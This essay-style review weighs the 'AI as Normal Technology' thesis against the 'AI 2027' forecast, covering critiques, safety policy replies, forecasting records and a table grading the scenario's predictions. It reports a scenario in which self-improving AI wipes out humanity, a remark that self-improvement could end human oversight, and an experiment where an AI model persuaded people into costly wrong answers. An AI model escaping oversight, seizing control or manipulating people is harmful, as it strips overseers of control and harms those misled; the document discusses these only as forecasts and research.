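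*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that change can be slow and still differ in kind from anything before it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do. If it will, human jobs disappear almost by definition, and if it won't, some remain. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that jobs would disappear in the first case, because they expect people to move to new tasks as automation makes the old ones cheap. But that answer works only while there are tasks that people do better than AI or that others want a person to do.

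*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* criticizes the word "normal". Its author heard Narayanan describe a future in which chief executives hand most big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Narayanan and his co-author partly concede the point, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear. Some historians of technology see no problem with the word. The talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, November 2026) described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

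In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic part of the thesis but rejects the part about safety. He concludes that AI's risks are not normal, because new abilities appear that even developers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, since a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. In their view, safety depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. They argue that restricting models would gain only a few months, because rivals catch up and publish their own. They want governments to focus on resilience instead, for example by screening orders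 for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

The reply makes the thesis more precise, but it also separates the part that history supports best from the part that matters most for safety. We cannot infer how quickly a hacker will adopt AI from decades of evidence on how slowly factories adopted motors. The reply also acknowledges that governments have so far done little to build resilience, so the safer path it describes depends on policies that mostly do not exist yet.

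### Can the thesis be refuted?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis "almost tautological". They say this core is the causal chain from invention to diffusion, not any particular forecast. Hardly anyone denies that people must use a technology before it affects the economy. No event could refute or support the thesis in that form.

Predictions based on the view of AI as a normal technology are riskier than the view itself. In an exchange with the "AI 2027" team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that 2027 would be much like 2025. That has been accurate so far for most workers, but not for research mathematicians.

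The essay's prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or an AI model tried to sway them. The model was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong answers, which cost them money. The essay's prediction was about trained persuaders, though, and these had no special training, so this experiment alone does not refute it. The prediction about forecasting still held in autumn 2025, when expert forecasters remained ahead of the best models on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest. The organisers' trend line showed the models catching up around the end of 2026.

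The position on self-improvement has been less consistent. The guide says that the thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, but a footnote says that it is more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main claim. Narayanan now defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, though he also argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The September note adds that full self-improvement could end the human oversight that control depends on, and proposes regulating it.

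For Narayanan and Kapoor, a company's announcement that it had achieved self-improvement would not settle whether AI is a normal technology. The economic half of their thesis would fail if jobs or output then changed across many industries within a few years instead of decades. The half about control would fail if people could no longer oversee the research. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early warning system, which would show when agents reach the thresholds of ability needed for large effects in different fields. They regard those thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient, so crossing one would test the thesis without refuting it.

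### The record of "AI 2027"

The rival forecast, "AI 2027", is much more specific. The AI Futures Project published it two weeks before the normal-technology essay. It describes a fictional company whose AI automates its own research. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and in one of two endings it wipes out humanity. The table compares the scenario's milestones with actual events.

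| Scenario date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Too early: the best models scored about 75% |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leader's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | Plausible, but nobody measured it at the time |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle | Partly right, though the cause is disputed |
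| January 2027 | AI makes algorithms improve three times as fast | Estimates for autumn 2026 run from 1.6 to 2.9 |
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers at AI research code | Not yet due |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

The estimates in the fourth row come from applying Cotra's method to METR's figures for Anthropic, and they carry the same uncertainty. They place Anthropic close to the scenario's path on the measure that matters most to its plot. The scenario was less accurate at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

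They have also changed their forecasts more than once. In December 2025 they pushed back their date for full automation of coding by years, mainly because they had come to expect less help from AI before that point. In November 2026 they moved their forecasts much earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

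Forecast dates that move by years in both directions within twelve months are imprecise, even though it is good practice to revise a forecast in response to evidence. The latest change also rests mainly on the estimate for one company's research. If the scenario came true in 2027 after its authors had abandoned that date, it would deserve some credit, but less than if they had kept to it.

Slow economic change barely helps to decide between the two views, because "AI 2027" also predicts that the economy will look fairly ordinary until 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario project, has a better record of predicting technology than society. The guide calls the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast of 2026 "eerily accurate" but says that those about society were mostly wrong in direction, which he has accepted.

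Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20% and expects full automation around 2040. These forecasts differ less than they seem to. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 60%, someone who now trusts both forecasters equally would favour Erdil by two to one (0.8 / 0.4) if no explosion happens before 2029, and Kokotajlo by three to one (0.6 / 0.2) if one does.
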